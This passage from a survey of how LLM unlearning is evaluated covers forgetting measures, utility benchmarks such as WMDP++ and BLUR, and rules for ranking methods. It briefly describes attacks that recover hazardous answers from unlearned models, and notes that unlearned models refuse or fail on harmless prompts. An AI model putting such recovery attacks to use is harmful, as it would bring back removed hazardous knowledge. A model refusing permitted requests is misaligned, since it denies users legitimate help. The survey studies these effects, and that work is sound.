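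Both tests also left out judging by another model, which can detect remaining knowledge that extraction strength misses. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) compared methods that apply the forget loss only to selected tokens, including FUNDIAL, a form of UNDIAL that targets nouns, and the paper's own method, ATWU, which learns which tokens to target. On TOFU's 10 percent task, the original model had an extraction strength of 0.706 on the forget set. FUNDIAL reduced it to 0.047 and ATWU to 0.035, so both seemed to have removed nearly everything. But a judge using the worst-case paraphrase test found that FUNDIAL had reduced correct answers by only 41 percent, compared with 84 percent for ATWU. TOFU's yes/no questions probably inflate what both models seem to remember, but they do not easily explain such a large difference. Extraction strength takes little compute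 and is a good measure for comparing many models, but a low value still needs checking with paraphrases before anyone treats the knowledge as gone.

### The lowest score or the retrained model's score

A measure also needs a target, and researchers disagree about what it should be. In the MUSE News comparison above, which method did better on verbatim recall depends on the target. GradDiff is clearly better if the goal is the lowest score, but the KL variant is better if the goal is to match the retrained model, because its score is 6.6 points away and GradDiff's is 15.9 points away.

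Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that forgetting should be measured against a retrained model. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, and would call it successful when the result is approximately indistinguishable from retraining without that set. A retrained model still gets some answers partly right because it can infer them from other things it knows. A model that refuses every question has a lower ROUGE score but behaves very differently from the retrained one. They find that MUSE uses two standards, since its privacy score uses the retrained model as its reference while its two memorisation scores count lower values as better. RWKU and WMDP have no retrained model, so by this definition they measure suppression of knowledge rather than unlearning.

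The argument also applies to knowledge beyond the questions in the forget set. Suppose a developer has to remove worked mathematics solutions that it trained a model on without permission. The model might then fail on those problems but still solve similar ones with skills it learned from the solutions. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a model trained without the solutions would have the same skills, which cannot be determined from a low score on the original problems.

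Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, provide evidence that the distinction matters in practice. They generated text and compared the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models assigned to it. On TOFU and an image-generation benchmark, methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual measures did not match the retrained model, and many produced models further from it than the original model was.

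Singh and colleagues argue that the lowest score is the right target, with zero correct answers under any phrasing, because a person who invokes the right to be forgotten wants the information to be unrecoverable. A retrained model that could still produce that person's address from other sources would not reassure them. The same reasoning applies to hazardous knowledge, where the developer cares about what users can get out of the model, not which documents the knowledge came from.

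The two positions mostly suit different requests. When the request is to delete particular texts, the retrained model is the better target, and scoring below it can expose the forget set to membership inference. When the request is to make a fact or skill unavailable, a low worst-case score is the better target, though the lowest score is not always best. On four-option questions, accuracy well below the 25 percent expected from guessing means that the model is avoiding the correct answers, which it could hardly do without retaining some of the knowledge. The choice of target also affects rankings. Dorna and colleagues' order of methods largely reverses when they leave out closeness to the retrained model, as the section on combining scores explains.

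## Measuring the capabilities a model loses

An unlearning method can score well on most measures of forgetting by ruining the model, so a comparison also has to measure utility, which is how well the model still performs on everything it was not meant to forget. Most papers report utility as one average over many topics. That average falls sharply if the model has broken down altogether, but it can barely change when severe damage is limited to subjects close to the target.

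### Averages over many topics

Studies that use WMDP usually report accuracy on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects. Most of these subjects have little to do with the forget set. If one subject supplies 2 percent of the questions and accuracy on it falls by 50 points, the overall score falls by only 1 point, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

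TOFU's standard measure, Model Utility, stays closer to the target. It uses three sets of questions, about the invented authors in the retain set, about real authors and about general facts. For each set it takes the answer probability, the ROUGE score and the truth ratio, which gives nine numbers $m_1, \dots, m_9$. Model Utility is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Model Utility} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/m_i}.$$

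If eight of the numbers are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.1, Model Utility is 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.72. However, each $m_i$ is an average over questions, so on the 10 percent task a model could lose everything it knew about 9 of the 180 remaining authors and its retain-set scores would fall by only about 5 percent.

Papers also compute utility on TOFU in different ways. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, give the name "Model Utility" to a different score, the average ROUGE-L recall on the retain set and some control questions. Dorna and colleagues change the score in another way. They divide it by the original model's value and combine it with a fluency check. Both groups tested these four methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B (the second column is for the 10 percent task):

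| Method | Utility in Dorna and colleagues | Utility in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| GradDiff | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| RMU | 0.61 | 0.74 |

RMU has the lowest utility in one study and the highest in the other. The two studies also tuned the methods differently, so their different definitions of utility may explain only part of the reversal. Utility scores from different papers can't be compared without checking how each was computed.

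### Safe questions close to the target

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, first released in August 2026, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) extended WMDP to test whether unlearning damages harmless knowledge close to its target. Their benchmark, WMDP++, adds 100 harmless questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity that are closely related to the hazardous ones. They had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions in each domain into 25 categories and write four new questions for each. They instructed it to match the technical depth and style of the originals but leave out laboratory protocols and working exploit code. A biology question might therefore cover a mechanism of action or the evolutionary history of a virus.

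WMDP++ also tests whether three attacks can recover the hazardous answers. One uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens to place before the question. The other two use prompts that an attacking model refines, in one case over several turns. The benchmark reports the highest accuracy across the three attacks.

Diamant and colleagues applied this to RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad. OrthoGrad takes the gradient of the forget loss and removes the part along the gradients of the retain examples, so that a small step should leave the retain loss unchanged. The tables give accuracy in percent. Lower is better in the first two numeric columns, and higher is better in the other three. "MMLU, same field" covers only high-school and college questions in the domain.

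Biology:

| Model and method | WMDP questions | Highest under attack | MMLU | MMLU, same field | Related safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 62.1 | 38 |
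| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

Cybersecurity:

| Model and method | WMDP questions | Highest under attack | MMLU | MMLU, same field | Related safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
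| Llama-3-8B, original | 44.4 | – | 60.1 | 55.5 | 97 |
| RMU | 26.6 | 26.6 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 25 |
| ELM | 30.2 | 32.8 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 38 |
| NPO | 36.2 | 41.7 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 77 |
| SimNPO | 27.6 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 29.0 | 35 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.6 | 40.0 | 41.1 | 29.0 | 57 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 41.8 | – | 58.7 | 56.5 | 96 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 31.8 | 57.6 | 52.0 | 46 |
| ELM | 29.3 | 34.9 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 35 |
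| NPO | 32.5 | 36.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 | 56 |
| SimNPO | 34.0 | 33.5 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 62 |
| OrthoGrad | 25.0 | 34.5 | 44.1 | 29.5 | 30 |

RMU on Zephyr-7B in biology is the clearest case. Accuracy on the related questions falls from 98 to 47, while MMLU falls by only one point, from 58.7 to 57.6. Reporting only MMLU could make the method look nearly free of side effects. Narrowing MMLU to biology would not have revealed the problem either, because that score drops by only three points.

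The loss is larger than the drop in raw accuracy, because a quarter of guesses are right by chance. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. This gives $k \approx 0.97$ for an accuracy of 98 percent and $k \approx 0.29$ for 47 percent. By this estimate, RMU removed about 70 percent of Zephyr-7B's knowledge of the answers to these harmless questions.

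On Llama-3-8B, RMU resists extraction best of the five methods, at 28.1 percent in biology. But MMLU accuracy drops from 60 to 40 percent, and accuracy on the related questions drops to 26 percent, which is near chance. The cybersecurity version scores near chance on the hazardous questions, MMLU and the related questions, so its low WMDP score is not evidence of selective forgetting.

In biology, SimNPO on Zephyr-7B is the only unlearned model that still answers more than half of the related questions. It also forgot the least, with 45.6 percent on the WMDP questions. (Its "highest under attack" score is lower than that, because the score leaves out the plain question. A true worst case would be at least 45.6.)

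A different prompt brings back some of the lost knowledge. When Diamant and colleagues put solved examples of related questions before each biology question, ELM's score on Zephyr-7B rose from 28 to 93 percent. With the same examples, the other four methods fell to 25 percent, including SimNPO, which had scored 67 percent without them. A score of exactly 25 percent from four models probably means that each gave the same letter every time. The original model stayed at 99 percent, so the examples were not confusing. ELM showed no such recovery on Llama-3-8B.

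The benchmark has several weaknesses. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The original models score between 96 and 100 percent on the related questions and much lower on WMDP, so the related questions are far easier than the WMDP questions they are meant to resemble, perhaps because the wrong options are implausible. With 100 questions, a score near 50 has a margin of error of about 10 points.

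The methods are not matched on utility either. On Zephyr-7B, Diamant and colleagues used released weights for every method except OrthoGrad. Where they tuned, they checked accuracy on WMDP and MMLU but not on related questions. The tables are therefore weak evidence about which method is most selective, but much better evidence that MMLU misses local damage, because that conclusion comes from comparing two scores of the same model.

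### How far the damage spreads

A set of related questions tests one distance from the target. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the whole range. They extracted 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, found the 1,000 nearest Wikipedia articles for each, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five multiple-choice questions per article, which came to about 353,000 distinct questions. The result is a curve. For a removed topic $c$, the ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average loss of accuracy on topics $c'$ at that distance:

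$$R_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' :\, d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta_0, c') - U(\theta, c')\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta$ the unlearned one, $U$ the accuracy on a topic's questions and $d$ the distance between two topics, which Rinberg and colleagues based on the similarity of the articles' text.

All eight methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy most near the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance from the target increased, while TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. For ELM and RMU, the two methods also tested on other models, the curves of accuracy against distance kept nearly the same shape, which suggests that the pattern depends more on the method than on the model.

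Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell much less on the nearest neighbours, and on new questions about the same topics, than on the WMDP questions themselves, which seems to contradict WMDP++. They conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact. They also suggest that the models unlearned the exact questions used in training, but this does not fit the usual WMDP set-up, in which methods train on papers and never see the questions.

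The difference may come from how the two groups wrote their questions. GPT-5.2 was instructed to imitate the style and depth of WMDP, whereas the RippleBench questions come from encyclopaedia articles and use plainer language. If unlearning mostly responds to specialist vocabulary, performance should drop most on harmless questions that use that vocabulary, as it does in WMDP++. Nobody has tested this directly. Text similarity also does not reliably indicate similar subject matter. For example, the nearest neighbour of the herbicide Agent Orange was an album of the same name.

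The correct answer is B or C in 82 percent of RippleBench's questions, a flaw that matters for badly damaged models. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons, because both models see the same questions. But a model so damaged that it answers every question with the same letter would score 10 percent if the letter is A and 44 percent if it is C.

### Prompts that mix forgotten and retained content

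Ordinary, harmless questions can overlap with the forget set. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon.

Hu and colleagues tested this kind of overlap by joining a forget question and an unrelated retain question in one prompt. They used ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of the original model's answer to the retain question the unlearned model reproduced. The table compares results for the retain question alone and in a mixed prompt. SCRUB, the only method not yet described, pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on forget data and keeps them close on retain data.

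| Method | Harry Potter: alone → mixed | WMDP: alone → mixed | RWKU: alone → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.09 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.29 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.05 |
| NPO with KL | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.11 |

Every method loses at least half of its score. In one example, a model unlearned on WMDP with gradient ascent and KL could still state Euler's theorem roughly correctly, though with nonsense tokens scattered through the answer. When the same request followed a question about cloning part of a norovirus, the model produced a few words about a mutation and then a long run of hash signs.

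Hu and colleagues do not report the original model's scores on mixed prompts. That model would also devote part of its answer to the first question, so the format may account for some of the drop. The scores also depend entirely on word overlap. *SEPS* (2025) reduces this problem by scoring the same ability on TOFU partly with a language-model judge.

A second BLUR test leaves the wording of an MMLU question unchanged but replaces one wrong option with a term from the forget set. A question on abstract algebra might offer "Mpro", a viral enzyme, as an answer. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 percent. The reported scores for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points, and some rose. RMU scrambles the model's activations on forget-set text, so one such term can disrupt its processing of an unrelated question. The other methods make such terms less probable, which Hu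 and colleagues suggest may help the model reject the wrong option.

### Answers the model has to write

A model can still do well on multiple-choice questions, which require only a letter, after it has stopped writing well. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) compared the two abilities in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversational tasks on which a language model grades the answers from 1 to 10, and wrote harmless prompts around keywords from the forget set. For a text about making a bomb by mixing two substances, a related prompt might be about mixing ingredients in cooking.

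| Method | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Related prompts, average grade | Related prompts with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% |
| NPO | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% |
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.3 → 7.0 | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% |

LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on randomly mismatched answers. The first three methods removed 50 harmful examples from Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the RMU row is for the released Zephyr-7B model, so it should not be ranked with the others. NPO did not lower the model's MMLU score, but it lowered the MT-Bench grade by about a tenth and the grade on related prompts by half. In a study of twelve methods, Fan and colleagues also found that NPO makes models worse at generation tasks.

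Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second model to find harmless prompts on which the unlearned model fails, and kept only the worst. RMU got the lowest grade on 98.7 percent of these prompts. This figure, the most quoted from the work, shows that such failures exist and are easy to find, but it is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

Training the LLMU model on the failed prompts to repair the damage brought its average grade on related prompts back above 7, but harmful answers also returned. Their share rose from zero to 10 percent with ordinary training and to 90 percent with a KL loss.

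Capability scores can also mislead when an unlearning method trains on the test questions. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 0.560 to as much as 0.607 with LLMU, gradient ascent and NPO, but these methods used TruthfulQA as their retain set. With RMU, which did not train on it, the score was 0.553.

Singh and colleagues measure the quality of written answers with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the unlearned model's replies to general instructions with those of the original model. They found that the choice of loss affects this score from the first steps of training. If the model gives probability $q$ to the first token of the refusal it has to learn, the gradient with respect to its output scores has size $2(1-q)$ under a KL loss and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ under JensUn's bounded loss. With $q = 0.001$, these are about 2 and 0.007.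 The retain loss has no gradient at the start because the model has not yet changed, so nothing counters the large first steps under KL. In their experiment, the KL version lost much of its answer quality early and never regained it, while JensUn's stayed roughly level.

Fluency checks test for a more basic failure, which is nonsensical text. Dorna and colleagues run a gibberish classifier on the model's replies to forget-related prompts, then take the harmonic mean of this score and Model Utility. The check is useful because Model Utility doesn't include those prompts. Cho and colleagues give examples from TOFU in which NPO answers forget questions with unrelated gibberish and DPO consistently refuses. A retrained model would do neither. The classifier should flag the NPO replies but pass the refusals, since refusals are fluent.

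BLUR uses perplexity under the original model for the same purpose, but this is a weaker check because short or repetitive text is easy to predict, whether or not it answers the question. On RWKU's retain questions, NPO's answers had a perplexity of 2.1, slightly better than the original model's 2.3, although they shared only 19 percent of that model's wording.

Unlearning can make a model refuse harmless requests, and these refusals should be counted separately. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that also handle images. The method takes innocent phrase patterns from the forget-set answers, such as step-by-step instructions or "fill A with B", and applies them to harmless topics. It then records how often the model refuses and how good its other replies are. The same design would suit refusal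 methods for text-only models.

### A minimal set of utility tests

No single test covers all these losses, but six inexpensive ones cover most. Each should also be run on the original model, and on a retrained model where one exists, to check whether a low score comes from unlearning or from a hard question or odd format. None of the questions should appear in the retain set. About 400 related questions would reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50 percent. Calibration, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, would need a separate test.

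| Test | What it detects | Methods with a known loss or clear risk |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General breakdown | RMU and SimNPO on Llama-3-8B |
| Safe questions close to the target, with and without solved examples | Local damage, and whether it depends on the prompt | All five methods in WMDP++ |
| Forget-set terms placed in unrelated questions | Disruption set off by vocabulary | RMU |
| Graded open-ended answers, such as MT-Bench or AlpacaEval | Poorer long answers and instruction following | LLMU, gradient ascent with KL, NPO |
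| Gibberish classifier on forget-related prompts | Incoherent text where the model used to know the answer | NPO |
| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | Refusals that spread beyond the target | A risk for refusal methods |

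## Combining forgetting and retention into one comparison

Tests like these give each model several scores, and often one method forgets more while another retains more capability. Ranking the methods then requires a rule for weighing forgetting against utility, and the choice of rule can decide which method ranks first. Dorna and colleagues published two rankings of the same eight unlearned models, and the method ranked last in one is first in the other.

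### Averages and distances

Let $F$ be a forgetting score and $R$ a retention score, both from 0 to 1 with higher values better. Papers combine them in at least four ways:

$$\text{harmonic mean} = \frac{2FR}{F+R}, \qquad \text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{F+R}{2},$$

$$\text{root mean square} = \sqrt{\frac{F^2+R^2}{2}}, \qquad \text{distance} = \sqrt{(1-F)^2+(1-R)^2}.$$

The distance is between the model's scores and an ideal point where both scores are 1, so lower is better. Three hypothetical models show how the formulas differ.

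| Model | $F$ | $R$ | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Root mean square | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Forgets more, keeps less | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Untouched original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The harmonic mean, which TOFU's Model Utility also uses, scores the balanced model higher and gives the original model, before unlearning, a score of zero. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses it so that a strong score cannot hide a weak one.

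The arithmetic mean does not distinguish between the first two models and gives the untouched original a score of 0.5. *Open-MMUnlearning* uses this mean to pick a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for each method. Yüce and colleagues take the share of forget-set performance that unlearning removed and subtract the share of retain-set performance that was lost. This equals $F + R - 1$, so it normally ranks models in the same order as the arithmetic mean, but it has the advantage of giving both an untouched model and a completely broken one a score of 0.

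For a given average, the root mean square is higher when the scores are more unequal, and here it puts the untouched model above the balanced one. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for one of its overall scores. On TOFU's 10 percent task with Llama-3.2-3B, the original model scores 5.57, a tuned GradDiff model scores 5.64, and the best model in the comparison scores 8.45. Comparison with the original model shows that GradDiff's score is barely better than that of a model with no unlearning.

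### Two rankings of the same eight models

Dorna and colleagues compared their eight methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, using three scores from 0 to 1. The forgetting score $M$, which they call memorization, is the harmonic mean of four measures from the section on forgetting, each subtracted from 1: extraction strength, exact memorization, paraphrased probability and truth ratio. The privacy score $P$ is the harmonic mean of four membership inference scores, each of which is higher when the model behaves more like the retrained model under that attack. The utility score $U$ combines Model Utility with the fluency check. The overall score is

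$$\frac{3}{1/M + 1/P + 1/U}.$$

An appendix ranks the same models again without privacy, using the harmonic mean $2/(1/M + 1/U)$. The table's last column is an arithmetic mean calculated for this report from the published scores. The retrained model's 0.47 was also calculated for this report, as explained below.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Harmonic mean without privacy | Arithmetic mean of all three |
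|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
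| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

With privacy, SimNPO is first and GradDiff last:

$$\text{SimNPO: } \frac{3}{1/0.32 + 1/0.63 + 1/1.00} \approx 0.53, \qquad \text{GradDiff: } \frac{3}{1/0.97 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.79} \approx 0.01.$$

Without it, GradDiff is first and SimNPO sixth:

$$\text{GradDiff: } \frac{2}{1/0.97 + 1/0.79} \approx 0.87, \qquad \text{SimNPO: } \frac{2}{1/0.32 + 1/1.00} \approx 0.48.$$

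(The published figure for SimNPO is 0.49, a rounding difference.)

Over-unlearning explains this. GradDiff makes the forget answers so unlikely that they stand out under membership inference, which improves its forgetting score but worsens its privacy score. SimNPO stops close to the retrained model, with a forgetting score of 0.32 against the retrained model's 0.31, and this greatly lowers its total score when forgetting counts for half.

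The ranking also depends heavily on the use of a harmonic mean, which can never exceed three times the lowest of three scores. GradDiff's privacy score therefore limits its combined score to about 0.01, whatever its other two scores are. An arithmetic mean of the same scores would rank it second of the eight methods. The harmonic mean also leaves AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO nearly tied, since each has a privacy score of 0.06 and so cannot have a combined score above 0.18.

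Dorna and colleagues also chose each method's settings by the score without privacy, because a developer would not have the retrained model needed to compute the privacy score. This favours settings that over-unlearn. A gentler NPO run might have ranked much higher with privacy included, so NPO's place in that ranking reflects how they picked the run as much as the method itself.

### When methods beat the retrained model

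The appendix table gives the retrained model an overall score of 0.58 without privacy, the same as in the main table. This appears to be a copying error, because the two remaining scores give

$$\frac{2}{1/0.31 + 1/0.99} \approx 0.47.$$

With the corrected value, six of the eight methods beat the retrained model, though SimNPO does so only barely. With privacy included, none does.

If an unlearned model scores higher on forgetting than a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, it suppresses the answers more than it would if it had never seen that data. This is appropriate when the request is to make a fact unavailable, but it is over-unlearning when the request is to delete particular texts.

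The same problem affects the deviation score, a version of the distance formula introduced in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025):

$$\text{Deviation score} = 100\sqrt{\text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1 - \text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}})^2}.$$

ROUGE here counts single words shared with the reference answer, and lower combined scores are better. A model scores 100 if it recalls both the forget and retain sets perfectly, or if it recalls neither. The paper uses this combined score to test LUNAR, which redirects the activations for forget questions towards those the model produces when it says it cannot answer. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, LUNAR scored 14.9, DPO 15.2 and the retrained model 31.7. On Qwen2-7B, even plain gradient ascent scored better than the retrained model (27.5 against 36.1).

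The paper interprets such results as a weakness of retraining, since a user can put the deleted information back into the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the formula's ideal point requires a model's answers to forget questions to share no words with the reference answers, but a fluent model's answers share some words even with reference answers it has never seen.

One remedy is to measure each method's distance from the retrained model's scores. On forgetting and utility in the table above, SimNPO then ranks first, at a distance of about 0.01, and GradDiff last, at about 0.69. These are also the first and last methods in the ranking with privacy, so changing the target is enough to reproduce both positions without a privacy score.

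### Setting a floor under utility

An evaluator can avoid averaging forgetting and utility by setting a utility floor, rejecting every model below it and ranking the rest by forgetting alone. This suits a developer who knows how much utility the product can lose. The LUNAR paper tuned its baselines this way, choosing the learning rate that produced the most forgetting among those that kept retain performance above a threshold.

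The winner depends on the utility floor. In Dorna and colleagues' table, GradDiff wins with a floor of 0.75, AltPO with 0.95, NPO with 0.99 and SimNPO with 1.00. RMU is second in the ranking that includes privacy, but it does not win at any floor because GradDiff beats it on both forgetting and utility.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at a perplexity of 10 on retain answers. It measures leakage, the percentage of test prompts where the model's reply is very similar in meaning to the deleted answer. The paper's method, GraphSU, also applies forgetting to training examples related to the forget set. SELU is another unlearning method, and GRU removes the part of the forget gradient that conflicts with the retain gradient. The table shows how the best method changes with the limit when GPT-2 Medium must forget complete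 TOFU answers.

| Highest perplexity allowed | Method with the least leakage | Leakage (%) | Its perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | DPO | 99.9 | 1.24 |
| 3 | SELU | 92.9 | 1.29 |
| 5 to 50 | GraphSU | 46.8 | 3.27 |
| No limit | GRU | 38.1 | 79.11 |

Khan and colleagues call the limit of 10 a practical guardrail, and point out that GraphSU has the least leakage at every limit from 5 to 50, so the exact choice within this range does not change which method comes first. GRU has the least leakage only when there is effectively no limit. A perplexity of 79 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 79 equally likely tokens each time.

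When the utility floor is strict, the top-ranked methods have hardly forgotten anything. In a matched run, the original model leaked 91.3 percent, slightly less than the models trained with DPO or SELU. A comparison with a utility floor therefore also needs a minimum level of forgetting, or the top-ranked model may be one that barely changed.

A fixed perplexity limit does not carry over from one model to another. When Khan and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.2-3B, all nine methods had a perplexity below 2, so a limit of 10 excluded none of them. GraphSU had the least leakage, 13.3 percent against 90.0 for the next best method, but also the highest perplexity, 1.96. A limit of 1.5 would have excluded only GraphSU. Stating the limit relative to the original model's perplexity would make it easier to apply across models.

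### Matching retention before comparing forgetting

A floor on utility still lets one method pass easily while another barely qualifies. Wang and colleagues try to remove this difference through what they call calibration, which uses the model's weights (its parameters) to bring every unlearned model to about the same level of retention.

1. Unlearn as usual, which turns the original weights $\theta_0$ into the unlearned weights $\theta_u$.
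2. Mix the two sets of weights, number by number, with a share $\alpha$ from the unlearned model:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

3. Find the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixed model keeps more than a set fraction $\tau$ of the original model's extraction strength (ES) on the retain set:

$$\max\big\{\alpha : \text{ES}(D_r;\theta_\alpha) > \tau\,\text{ES}(D_r;\theta_0)\big\}.$$

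4. Compare the mixed models' extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better.

Llama-2-7B starts with an extraction strength of 0.83 on the retain set. If $\tau$ is 0.9, calibration uses as much of each method's unlearned weights as it can while keeping that score above about 0.75. If a method did heavy damage, calibration has to undo more of its change to the weights, which also undoes some of its forgetting. In Wang and colleagues' opening example, gradient ascent forgets more than NPO but retains less. After calibration, NPO forgets more at a similar level of retention.

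An alternative to mixing is to retune each method until their retention matches. Wang and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation and often fails, because small changes in settings can cause large jumps in behaviour. Mixing needs no further training. Yang and colleagues' timings support the point about computation. On Llama-3.2-1B, one GradDiff training run took about 10 minutes, while measuring extraction strength took about 3 seconds.

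Calibration assumes that forgetting and retention change smoothly and in a consistent direction as $\alpha$ rises. Otherwise, the largest acceptable $\alpha$ may not be a sensible choice. Wang and colleagues found this pattern overall with two models and four methods on TOFU's 5 percent task. Yang and colleagues often found the best deviation scores at weights between those of separately trained models, which adds some support. Calibration also assumes that the mixed model is a fair stand-in for a gentler run of the same method. This is harder to justify, because gentler training need not pass through any point on the straight line between the two sets of weights.

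The match in retention is only approximate. On TOFU's 10 percent task with Llama-2-7B, the calibrated models kept between 85 percent (gradient ascent) and 95 percent (RMU) of the original retain score. GradDiff and NPO each kept 94 percent, so their forget scores of 0.10 and 0.37 are comparable. A small gap in forget scores between gradient ascent and RMU would be harder to interpret.

Dorna and colleagues object that calibration relies on extraction strength for both sides of the comparison. Nobody has shown that this one measure covers every aspect of forgetting, and it does not measure fluency on forget questions or many other parts of utility. Calibration also includes no privacy measure, so nothing penalises a method for forgetting more than the retrained model would. Mixing in the original weights may reduce over-unlearning, but step 4 still rewards any that remains. They also consider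 it an open question whether the measure used to select a model should be separate from the one used to rank it, and acknowledge that their own procedure shares these weaknesses to a lesser degree.

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the weights on the two losses until the methods forget about equally, then compares retention. This suits requests with a fixed forgetting target, such as guessing-level accuracy on WMDP. On the WMDP biology questions, versions of the same method were within three points of each other on forgetting. On RWKU, the gaps reached eight points, which is too large to treat the methods as matched.

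### Frontiers over many settings

A Pareto frontier consists of the operating points that no other point beats on both forgetting and utility, so it needs no weights, floor or matching. In Dorna and colleagues' table that excludes privacy, these points are GradDiff, AltPO, NPO and SimNPO, the same four methods that win at some utility floor. The frontier rules out the other four methods, but the user must still choose among these. It also does not solve the problem of the target. SimNPO scores slightly higher than the retrained model on both measures, so the retrained model is not on the frontier either.

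Xiao and colleagues used frontier plots to test two ways of combining the forget and retain gradients. When the gradients conflict, PCGrad removes the conflicting part of the forget gradient. For each parameter, SAGO uses the forget gradient if the two agree in direction and the retain gradient if they disagree. The table gives their results for RWKU with Llama-3-8B. The retention score comes from questions about people related to the targets. Every method here uses the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

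| Method | ROUGE on forget questions (lower is better) | ROUGE on related people (higher is better) | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 10.7 | 15.5 | No |
| GradDiff with PCGrad | 2.3 | 18.8 | Yes |
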